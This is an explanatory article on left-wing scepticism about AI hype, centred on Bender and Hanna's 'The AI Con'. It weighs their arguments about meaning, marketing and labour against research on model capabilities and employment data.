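# Left-wing scepticism about AI hype and "The AI Con"

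## Who the hype sceptics are and where they came from

The hype sceptics are a loose group of left-wing academics, journalists and activists who regard most claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, and most warnings that it could end humanity, as corporate hype. They hold that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not understand the text they produce, and that the industry selling them is conning workers and the public. They also hold that talk of human extinction helps sell these programs by making them seem very powerful. The best-known statement of these views is *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, though several others in the group would put at least one of the three claims more mildly.

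### Some terms

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. After "she put the kettle on the", the word "stove" should get a high probability and "giraffe" almost none. Engineers start with a network whose billions of internal numbers are random, feed it huge amounts of text, and after each prediction adjust the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Descriptions like "autocomplete" come from this loop. Companies usually then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as code that has to run. The finished product still writes one word or piece of a word at a time, but its probabilities no longer reflect only what people tend to write on the web.

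In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna define hype as puffing up a person, product or technique into something you must buy or invest in as early as possible, or else miss out on pleasure, money or market share. A product can work well and still be hyped in this sense. One of their examples is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, hoarse and sweating on a stage in 1999, getting a hall of programmers to chant "developers" over what they regard as mundane software. They think AI hype adds an old fantasy of sentient machines.

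They also object to the term "AI", which covers software that helps to set bail, sorts photographs, recommends films, transcribes speech or generates text. Bender and Hanna would rather talk about "automation" and ask what exactly someone is automating. They worry that trust in one product carries over to another, so that a person charmed by a chatbot becomes readier to let software decide who gets social benefits. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the marketing back to the term's first use in 1955, when John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name for a mix of problems that would appeal to a funder. Bender and Hanna do not oppose machine learning as such. They approve of modern spell-checkers, and of software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look.

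Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and p(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe. People arrive at it by judgement, not measurement, and their figures vary widely. In late 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asked the guests at a Senate forum for theirs, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna open their book with that scene. They call the estimates "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact", and they complain that the number distracts from people whom automated systems have already harmed, such as Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested him in front of his young daughters in 2020 after face-recognition software matched his licence photograph to footage of another man's theft. Bender and Hanna use "boosters" for people who promise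 that AI will transform the world for the better and "doomers" for those who warn that it may destroy it.

### From a dispute at Google to a podcast

Bender came to the subject from linguistics, where she had worked for years on computer grammars for many human languages. In 2020 she and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a program trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. That autumn she wrote a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models with several colleagues, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's Ethical AI team. The paper introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning.

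Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if the company refused them. In early December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had ignored relevant work. Many Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, and the paper appeared the following month with one author listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Other researchers have since cited it around 8,000 times, according to the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*. Although the dispute doesn't show whether the paper was right, it explains much of the camp's distrust of company-funded research, because several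 of its leading members had watched a company push out the people it employed to find fault.

A year after leaving, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), with money from charitable foundations, to study AI independently of the big companies. Hanna, who had been a research scientist on the same Google team, became its director of research.

Bender and Hanna met online in 2020 and worked together on papers, led by the researcher Deb Raji, about the field's poor habits in testing systems and handling data. They were also in group chats where critics of AI shared the worst of the hype and the nasty replies they got. In one of these chats, in April 2022, Mitchell proposed answering long pieces of hype in the manner of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters talk over bad science-fiction films. A few months later Bender picked a blog post by Blaise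 Agüera y Arcas of Google, with an estimated reading time of an hour, and she and Hanna read it aloud and mocked it on the streaming site Twitch. They did not finish it in the first hour or in a second session. The first streams went out in August 2022 and became a podcast in spring 2023, as the pair told Justin Hendrix (2025) in *Taking on the AI Con*. The podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, had reached its 78th episode by May 2026, and its guests have included the writer Naomi Klein.

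### The book

*The AI Con* grew out of the podcast. Bender and Hanna wrote it in late 2024, at what they took to be the height of a bubble, and it came out in May 2025. They say their main aim is to inhibit the *next* tech bubble, which is odd to read now because they assumed this one was about to end.

The first of the seven chapters defines hype and recounts the history of the field from the 1950s. The closest it has to a hero is Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT professor who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was shocked at how readily people credited it with a mind, and spent the rest of his life as a critic of AI. Chapter 2 challenges the idea of thinking machines. The next three chapters cover areas where companies sell AI, with chapter 3 on the workplace, chapter 4 on social services such as medicine, and chapter 5 on art, journalism and science. Chapter 6, whose title ends "Why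 None of That Makes Sense", deals with boosters and doomers together, and chapter 7 asks what readers can do. The book covers all three of the camp's claims but gives by far the most space to the con.

Bender and Hanna use ridicule deliberately. 404 Media's podcast interview *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)* takes its title from the practice, and when Hendrix called the tone of their own show mirthful, Bender corrected him: "It's snarky." Their book gives readers joke names to use in place of "AI", including "mathy maths" and SALAMI, which stands for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. Bender has explained that the question "does AI understand?" sounds absurd when SALAMI replaces "AI". The substitution is a fair test of how much an advertisement relies on the word "intelligence", but it is a poor test of the machine, because the same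 question sounds just as absurd about a brain described as three pounds of wet fat.

Reviewers mostly liked *The AI Con*. On the book's website Bender and Hanna quote the *Guardian*, whose reviewer found them "refreshingly sarcastic", and *Kirkus Reviews*, which called the book "a refreshingly contrarian take". The *Los Angeles Review of Books* attributed much of the book's force to a tone "both straightforward and sharply comical". Bender and Hanna chose these quotes, most of which praise the book's manner. The *New Scientist* reviewer was more careful, calling many of Bender and Hanna's arguments about social harm correct even if the systems "might be more powerful than they suggest". A hostile review by the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, *"The AI Con" Con*, focuses on whether the book underestimates these systems. The blogger thinks it describes the AI of 2020 accurately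 enough, and complains that Bender and Hanna admit to not using the technology they discuss.

### Who else belongs, and where they differ

The book's endorsements give a rough idea of its politics. The endorsers include Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, and Grace Blakeley, a left-wing economics writer. Gebru praises the authors for their independence from AI companies and for making plain "what AI is, what it is not". Karen Hao, the reporter who wrote *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI, praises them for showing how the companies "wield and weaponize language". Hao herself writes about power, especially what the companies take from other people to build their models, and her argument does not depend on the models being stupid.

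Cory Doctorow, the novelist and technology critic, sounds much like Bender when he calls AI "just a word guessing program", as he did in a speech published in December 2025, but his interest is in the money. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Doctorow's description of the promise made to investors that an AI will do your job, and your boss will fire you, keep half your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. Doctorow expects the investment bubble to burst. He also expects, and hopes, that small open models running on people's own computers will survive as mundane tools, according to *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, an online post about his book on AI. In early 2026 Bender wrote that she was disappointed to see him "misconstrue" the critics' work, and complained of people who lump all uses of language models together. She defends some of those uses,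 including a transcription system that Māori people built for their own language.

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, argues mostly from company accounts. He says that AI firms spend far more than they can hope to earn and that the whole industry will collapse. This claim doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

Brian Merchant, a former *Los Angeles Times* technology columnist, is the hype sceptic furthest from thinking AI products worthless. He wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a history of the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s but, by his account, did not object to machines that helped them do their work. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Jon Bateman asked him whether he thought AI useless or dangerously powerful, and Merchant disliked the choice. He would "definitely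 not go so far as to say" that it is not useful, and he grants that it can write decent routine code. He cares more about what management can do with it, such as justifying layoffs or lower pay, which does not require the technology to be especially good.

The magazines are harder to classify than the people. Kagan-Kans, who thinks the left is making a serious mistake, quoted *The Nation*, *n+1*, *The New Republic* and *The New York Review of Books* to show a consensus. *The Nation* had printed the view that AI knows things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5, and *n+1*, a literary and political journal, had printed the view that language models offer "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but no judgement. The quotations are real, but a critic chose them, and one sentence does not establish a magazine's position. *The Nation* is a partner in *Tech Won't Save Us*, a sceptical podcast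 on which Marx (2026), in *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology w/ Gita Jackson*, discussed why the left's hatred of AI is justified, but it also co-published a book that takes seriously the prospect that machines will replace human labour. *Current Affairs*, the socialist magazine that Nathan J. Robinson edits, published a sympathetic interview with Merchant, *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), which again makes a case about whom machinery serves. The unqualified claim that AI is just autocomplete is most popular on social media. Kagan-Kans cites a post with more than 70,000 likes, typical of what he finds on Bluesky and similar sites, claiming that ChatGPT does not know things and merely "autocompletes sentences".

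### Where the camp ends

Hostility to the AI companies does not make someone a hype sceptic in the sense used here. *The Nation* co-published *Obsolete*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who wants to stop the companies' attempt to replace human workers because he thinks it might succeed. Lovely (2026), in *Help me launch Obsolete*, calls his position "AI reform" and contrasts it with both "the skeptics who reflexively dismiss the technology's potential" and an AI safety movement that he finds too narrowly technical. The reviewer in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) opens with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't just give the problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which then solves it in minutes. The reviewer, writing in a socialist magazine, treats this capability as a plain fact of working life. The socialist writer Leigh Phillips is not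 a hype sceptic in this sense either.

Bernie Sanders, the most famous politician of the American left, also falls outside the camp, and his case shows how strict it is about whom it includes. In late 2025 Sanders wrote in the *Guardian* of a "very real fear" that a super-intelligent AI could come to control the planet. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, replied in the podcast's newsletter. She backed much of what his Senate committee had proposed for workers, including a 32-hour week and a "robot tax", but objected that its staff had used ChatGPT to estimate job losses and that he took his cues from doomers. By the following May the podcast was describing his "descent into doomerism", in the notes to Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. The two sides are close on labour policy but disagree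 about whether AI could ever become powerful enough to control the planet.

Some sceptics do not argue from the left. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has said for years that language models are unreliable and that their makers oversell them, and left-wing sceptics would agree with much of that. But his complaint is that the industry has invested in the wrong method. He thinks other methods could produce human-level AI, has founded AI companies, and in 2023 signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

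Opponents call the camp's position "AI denial". Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who considers himself a progressive, makes the charge most sharply in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, which compares the left's attitude to AI with the right's attitude to climate change. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist, writes of "woke-progressive dismissiveness" in *The left need sharper AI politics*. Bracy, a progressive who wants her own side to win, makes a similar complaint in *The Critics are Right*. The word "denial" assumes that the evidence is settled, which the sceptics dispute. Bender responded in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter in January 2026 with "Resistance Isn't Denialism", where she writes of people "resisting the project of 'AI'". Merchant is happy to be called a "Luddite". Gita Jackson, a co-founder of the games and culture site Aftermath, replied with an article headlined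 *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*.

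## The claim that language models do not understand

On the jacket of the British edition of Bender and Hanna's book, the publisher asks whether AI will take over the world ("no"), whether scientists have created something that can think on its own ("they wish"), whether AI will replace all our jobs ("LOL") and whether computers are about to beat humans at everything ("definitely not"). Only the second question is about thinking. The sceptics have serious arguments about it, but people often use those arguments to settle the other three questions, where they help much less.

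### "AI" as a marketing term

Bender and Hanna's argument about the word "AI" goes roughly like this:

1. People use "AI" for at least five kinds of automation: making decisions about people, classifying things, recommending things, converting information from one format to another, and generating text or images.
2. Engineers built these systems separately for separate purposes, and no single technology unites them.
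3. Sellers use the label when they profit from making a product seem human. A calculator beats any person at arithmetic, yet nobody sells it as AI.
4. So "AI" is a marketing term, and success with one kind of system is no reason to trust another.

Bender states premise 2 most strongly in her January 2026 encyclopedia article. She writes that programs for predicting protein shapes, playing chess, translating and chatting are "all separate systems", and that "even if some of them use similar components, they are all purpose-built". In her view, people who imagine a single system doing all these jobs fall for the illusion of a machine that learns flexibly.

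Premise 1 is plainly true, and the history supports premise 3. Before the 2010s, when AI was out of fashion, companies selling speech synthesis and machine translation avoided the label. But the same history counts against premise 2. By Bender and Hanna's own account, this changed when one method, deep learning, became practical, and engineers then used it for faces, speech, translation and text. "Purpose-built" accurately describes a protein-folding program, but not a current chatbot, which can translate a letter, describe a photograph and write a program with the same trained network. *"The AI Con" Con* adds that hardly any word has a precise definition, and suggests "a computer that performs cognitive tasks similar to those of humans" as an adequate definition of AI.

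The second half of the conclusion is still good advice, since a chatbot's excellent French does not make a bail algorithm fair. In her February 2026 lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender gave a practical reason for distinguishing between the systems: text generators become harder to criticise when they share a name with useful protein models. But none of this is evidence about what any particular system can do.

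### The octopus

The argument about meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, the paper that Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

1. A language pairs forms, such as sounds or marks, with meanings, and meanings involve something outside the text: things in the world, or what a speaker intends.
2. To understand an expression is to get from its form to what the speaker intends by it.
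3. A language model's training data contains only form.
4. A model cannot learn what is not in its training data.
5. So a model trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means working out i from e. A model's training data contains billions of expressions but no intents. Premise 4 is close to the wording of Bender (2024), who puts "learned" in scare quotes.

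In her 2026 lecture, Bender used an exchange between friends to show that a speaker's intent is not in the words. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. A friend says yes. The first person concludes that the friend recommends taking the umbrella, and the friend protests that she never said so. Both know what every word means, but they disagree about what she committed herself to by saying yes.

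Bender and Koller illustrate their conclusion with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen land and knows no English, taps the cable. It learns which signals tend to follow which until it can predict B's replies well, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It can manage small talk. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, it can get by with vague congratulations. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is. Harder queries like this would reveal how shallow its understanding was, as Guerzhoy (2024) summarises the point in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. Bender and Koller typed A's plea into GPT-2,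 OpenAI's 2019 language model, and got useless replies.

Premises 1 and 2 are definitions, and much of the argument depends on them. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the reasoning "straightforward and convincing under some (but not all) mainstream definitions" of meaning. A philosopher who thinks that a word's meaning is how people use it and what they infer from it could accept that a text-only system grasps at least some meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) similarly objects that, on Bender and Koller's account, systems restricted to form fail "by definition".

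That makes the bear puzzling. If form-only systems lack meaning by definition, the story doesn't need an emergency. If the emergency matters because failure shows that the octopus doesn't understand, then sensible advice about bears and sticks should count as evidence of understanding, and current chatbots give it readily. Bender could reply that the web is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had heard only two islanders. That is a fair distinction, but it implies that form alone can carry enough information to pass the test.

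Premise 3 was true of the models Bender and Koller had in mind, but it is no longer true of the leading ones, which companies also train on images and sound. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) imagines the cable also carrying pictures, sound and sensor readings from the islands. The octopus might still have too little data, but that would be a practical limit and perhaps no longer a limit in principle. Bender and Koller seem to have allowed for this.

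Companies also train models by reinforcement, rewarding answers that succeed. Bender and Koller also argued that a model trained on Java programs, without ever seeing what any program does when it runs, could not learn to execute the code. Companies now run the code their models write and reward the models if the code passes its tests. A program's meaning is mostly what it does, so this training does connect form with something beyond it. It is much less clear that a reward connects the word "toothache" with the pain itself.

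Experimental evidence also counts against a strict reading of premise 4. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal numbers, and when they changed those numbers to flip a disc, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. In learning to predict the lists of moves, the network had built a model of the board they described. This shows that a network can learn things its data never displays. It doesn't show that prediction yields a model of everything, because the moves in Othello completely determine the state of the board, while text doesn't completely determine the facts about islands and bears.

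*The Dangers of Underclaiming* also objects to how other researchers cite Bender and Koller's paper, as if it had found a specific fault in recent models. It had not, because its argument applies equally to a terrible text-only model and a perfect one, and so cannot predict which of them a company will build.

### The parrots paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the harms of making language models larger, although its title became an insult for chatbots. Training a basic version of BERT, a Google language model, took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. A heavier training procedure, in which software also searched for the best network design, emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person emits about 5 tonnes a year. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues asked whether people in the Maldives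 or in flooded parts of Sudan should suffer the climate damage from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Bender and colleagues objected that engineers were collecting more text than anyone could examine. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 570 gigabytes of text. Internet users are younger than the world's population and more often live in rich countries, and the methods for collecting and filtering web pages narrow the range of voices further. Bender and colleagues argued that the resulting data overrepresents white supremacist and misogynistic views, among others, and that models trained on it can amplify them. They recommended collecting only as much data as a project could document.

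These points don't depend on whether models understand language. A model that understood everything it read would still use electricity and could still pick up prejudices from the text. The 284-tonne figure is much higher than for an ordinary training run because it includes the search through designs, but the paper also gives the much smaller figure for BERT.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" adopts Bender and Koller's conclusion about understanding and warns that readers tend to find meaning where there is none. It accepts that language models succeed, but only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", which in 2021 seemed to be a narrow range.

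### Is it just autocomplete?

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and that they write by making statistically informed guesses about the next word. Kelsey Piper replied the following year in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into a version of GPT-2 that had completed only the first stage of training, on raw text. It continued with an invented president who resigned under fire. When she also asked for iambic pentameter, it produced a passage about a Mrs Taylor and her letters. A current chatbot answered with Rutherford B. Hayes, in mediocre verse. Piper attributes the difference to the later stages of training.

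The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 is also a very small model, as Piper partly acknowledges. One of her readers objected that every language model still predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that later training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right about the mechanism, but the shift matters because later training can make a word more probable if it leads to an answer that works. The term "autocomplete" describes how a model produces text, but not which text its training has made likely.

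In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk accepts that chatbots predict words but denies that much follows from this. He argues that if they do in a moment what took skilled people weeks, the world changes whatever the method. That seems right. He also suggests that human thought rests on pattern-matching, and *"The AI Con" Con* says something similar about neurons. This argument is weaker, because even if brains learn by association, it doesn't follow that any machine that does so has what brains have.

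Bender rejects the comparison altogether. In the lecture she used the question "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" to introduce dehumanisation. She cites work by Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who say that likening brains to computers grants the mind "less complexity than is owed". She also points out that children learn language in conversations with other people, where each side works out what the other is attending to and repairs misunderstandings. That is a real difference between a child and a language model, but it leaves open whether there are other ways to learn language. When the journalist Robert Wright pressed her on how anyone can know that a machine isn't conscious, she replied that she doesn't converse with people who won't take her humanity as an axiom. One can see why she finds the comparison insulting, but her reply doesn't answer Wright's question about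 machines.

Bender's other reply is to change how people talk. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), which she wrote with the computer scientist Nanna Inie, revives a complaint that Drew McDermott made in 1976. McDermott wrote that a programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove, and should call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands. Bender and Inie want people to say what a system is "good for", never "good at", and to avoid saying that a chatbot answers, lies or makes mistakes. They published a follow-up guide in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter in June 2026.

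McDermott's test is a good one, but it also limits the sceptics' argument, since a routine called G0034 may still work. Bender and Inie accept this when they write that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. Their position is consistent, and no test score could count against it, but it also makes no prediction about scores. Yet in the same article they describe these systems as "likely to under-deliver", which is a prediction about performance and needs separate evidence.

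### One proof, three claims

People who call a chatbot a parrot may mean that it does not understand, that its correct answers are luck, or that it can do nothing important. A mathematical result from October 2026 helps distinguish these three claims.

The problem 3-SAT can be described with a row of switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its switches is in the named position, and the problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so ten switches give about a thousand, and a few hundred give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods avoid trying every setting, but all the known ones still took exponential time in the worst case. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed δ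 > 0, every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases. Cook (2026) gives a short version of their hypothesis in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* and, as the title indicates, rejects it.

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog that an OpenAI model found a method whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). Because √log n grows without limit, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, and the hypothesis fails. In a post on *Computational Complexity* (2026), the blog he writes with Gasarch, Lance Fortnow called the announcement the week's big news.

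Luck is not a plausible explanation. OpenAI checked the result with Lean, a program that rejects a formal proof if any step breaks the rules. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the statement Lean verified correctly expresses the result, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Even if a company makes many attempts and publishes the one that works, no realistic number of random guesses would produce a long proof without a bad step. Anthropic also posted its own refutation that month, after an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

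The claim that language models can do nothing important fails too, though sceptics can point to Szeider's note. He calculated that the new algorithm just tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. So nobody will schedule trains or design chips faster with it. Its importance is theoretical, because for more than two decades researchers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems were hard, and those results have now lost their support.

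Whether the model understood what it proved remains open. Lean manipulates symbols according to rules, and nobody credits it with understanding. Producing the proof is therefore a task "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", and the sentence in the parrots paper still holds. But it excludes very little if such tasks include answering one of the central questions in the theory of computation. A sceptic can also point out that, although the model's proof was correct, people had to explain it to other people. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. According to Xu Yue (许悦, 2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the team wrote a clearer one before the release.

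### The record on ordinary work

Proving theorems suits machines unusually well because software can check the answer, which isn't true of most paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, while Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

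Five months after *The AI Con* came out, the best agent on the market failed at 39 projects out of 40, which helped the sceptics' case. Thirteen months later, the success rate had risen sixteenfold, a serious problem for anyone who had treated the earlier failure rate as inherent to the technology. A client would still be disappointed more often than not.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a more sceptical conclusion the same month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first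 attempts and chose their own output over better work by people.

Two models with nearly equal benchmark scores came out 17 points apart on real work, which supports Bender's long-standing argument that researchers wrongly treat benchmark scores as a measure of general ability. But an average of 82 per cent against a professional standard is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models merely string words together, and two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

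*"The AI Con" Con* says that Bender and Hanna don't use these systems, which is a common complaint. Mounk mocks a *New Yorker* writer who criticised ChatGPT without having tried it, and Piper's subtitle tells Harper to download Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The complaint doesn't weaken the argument about meaning, because using a chatbot can't settle that question. It is more relevant to judgements about what the products can do, though a critic who reads careful tests may know more than an enthusiast who relies on an anecdote. Piper's own anecdote is that Claude modified a video game for her while she did her job. The reader who objected to her account of prediction had also used Claude, to add a feature to a piece of software, but spent so long tracking down subtle bugs that using it saved no time and may have lost some.

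## The claim that AI is a con, and the case for refusing it

Bender and Hanna call AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets", a line that Kagan-Kans quotes against them. They mean more than that the products disappoint. Their account also covers who gains and who pays:

1. AI companies need investors and customers to fear missing out, so they promise more than their systems can do.
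2. Managers want to spend less on wages, so they buy the systems, which do the work badly.
3. The managers then dismiss workers, or keep a few on to correct the machine's output.
4. The public gets a worse service.

Doctorow gives a reason for step 1. Investors value the big technology companies on the assumption that they will keep growing, so each company needs a new story about growth when investors stop believing the old one. He thinks AI is the current story.

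### The reverse centaur

In Doctorow's terms, a centaur is a person who chooses to be helped by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person made to serve one. He explained the difference in a December 2025 speech, using an example from radiology.

Suppose a hospital's radiologists each read 100 X-rays a day. The hospital could buy software that offers a second opinion, and ask them to look again whenever it disagrees, even if they then read only 98. Doctorow would be delighted with that, but it makes radiology more expensive, and he doubts that anyone is investing hundreds of billions of dollars to do that. He expects the salesman to suggest that the hospital fire nine radiologists in ten and have the tenth approve the software's readings. With the same number of patients, that person must sign off 1,000 X-rays a day, which leaves about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. The software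 is usually right, so it is hard to stay alert for the X-ray it gets wrong. When it misses a tumour, the radiologist who signed the report gets the blame.

The software could be identical in both hospitals. The example is a good argument about who should decide how to use the software, but it doesn't show that the software is fake.

The camp's model for resisting this kind of arrangement is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, in which about 11,500 film and television writers stopped work for 148 days. AI was one of several issues. The writers feared that studios would generate poor scripts with AI and then hire writers to fix them at the rewrite rate, which is lower than the rate for a first draft. Under the contract they won, a writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it. The studio must also disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer, and cannot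 use that material to reduce the writer's credit or pay. Doctorow points out that the writers' union bargains with all the major studios at once, which few American workers can do. The studios also still needed writers, which helped the union win these terms.

### Can a useless tool take a job?

According to Bender and Hanna, AI won't replace your job but "will make your job a lot shittier". Doctorow goes further and says that bosses are "mass-firing productive workers and replacing them with janky AI". Kagan-Kans finds this picture "practically Cubist", because in it management fills jobs with a tool that supposedly cannot do them. If the tool is useless, it is unclear why skilled workers would have anything to fear from it.

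The usual reply is that the employer only has to believe in the technology. In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, told its helpline staff that it would close the line, days after they voted for a union. It still offered the public a chatbot called Tessa, though it denied that Tessa was a replacement. At the end of May it took Tessa down for giving dieting advice to people with eating disorders, but the helpline still closed. Merchant makes the general argument in an interview with Hayes, *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, which opens with the question of what happens when a technology can remake the world without working particularly well.

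This reply explains some dismissals, but a long wave of job losses across competitive industries would need tools that do at least part of the work. When a company in such an industry fires good staff by mistake, its customers should complain or go elsewhere. The mistake can last longer where people have no alternative, as in a benefits office.

Blix and Glimmer give a better answer in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*. They compare AI with IKEA furniture, much of which doesn't survive a house move but which sold because it was cheap and pushed mid-range furniture out of the market. They expect the same of AI, with perhaps one licensed therapist overseeing ten chat windows. They also argue that the threat of replacement can hold wages down before anyone loses a job, much as an employer's warnings about competition can discourage workers from joining a union.

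Blix and Glimmer, who write from the left, intend this as a criticism of the word "hype". They think the word serves to warn investors about a bad purchase, while workers need terms that help them fight their employers. Their answer meets Kagan-Kans's objection but gives up much of the claim that AI is a con, because an employer who buys cheap, mediocre work and sells it at a profit has got what he paid for.

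### What the payroll records show

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ran one of the best early tests. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots ought to affect early, such as journalism, software development and office work. They then matched the answers to government records of each person's monthly pay and hours. To estimate the effect of chatbots, they took the change in pay among people who used them and subtracted the change among similar people who didn't:

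effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Up to June 2024 the effect on pay and hours was about zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 1 per cent. Users reported saving 2.8 per cent of their working time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Experiments in some of the same occupations had found productivity gains of more than 15 per cent.

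The gap between 15 per cent and 3 per cent is a fair measure of what sceptics mean by hype. But the study is also some evidence against step 3 of their argument, because workplaces where many people used chatbots employed as many people as before. It better supports Merchant's complaint about who benefits. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gain reached workers as higher earnings, which comes to less than 0.2 per cent of pay.

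If fear of AI held down wages for everyone in an occupation, the method would not detect the loss, because users and non-users would lose equally and the subtraction would cancel it out.

In March 2026 Humlum and Vestergaard published a revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, with records up to December 2024. They still found no effect on pay or hours, this time ruling out effects larger than 2 per cent, but they put more emphasis on how work was changing. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, including checking the chatbots' output. That sounds like the clean-up work the sceptics describe, although users whose employers encouraged chatbots also reported greater benefits, including to job satisfaction. The records end before AI agents became capable of long tasks, so they provide little evidence about the systems on sale now.

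More recent American figures look worse for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, used records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and had grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the most exposed occupations had therefore fallen by 19 per cent relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

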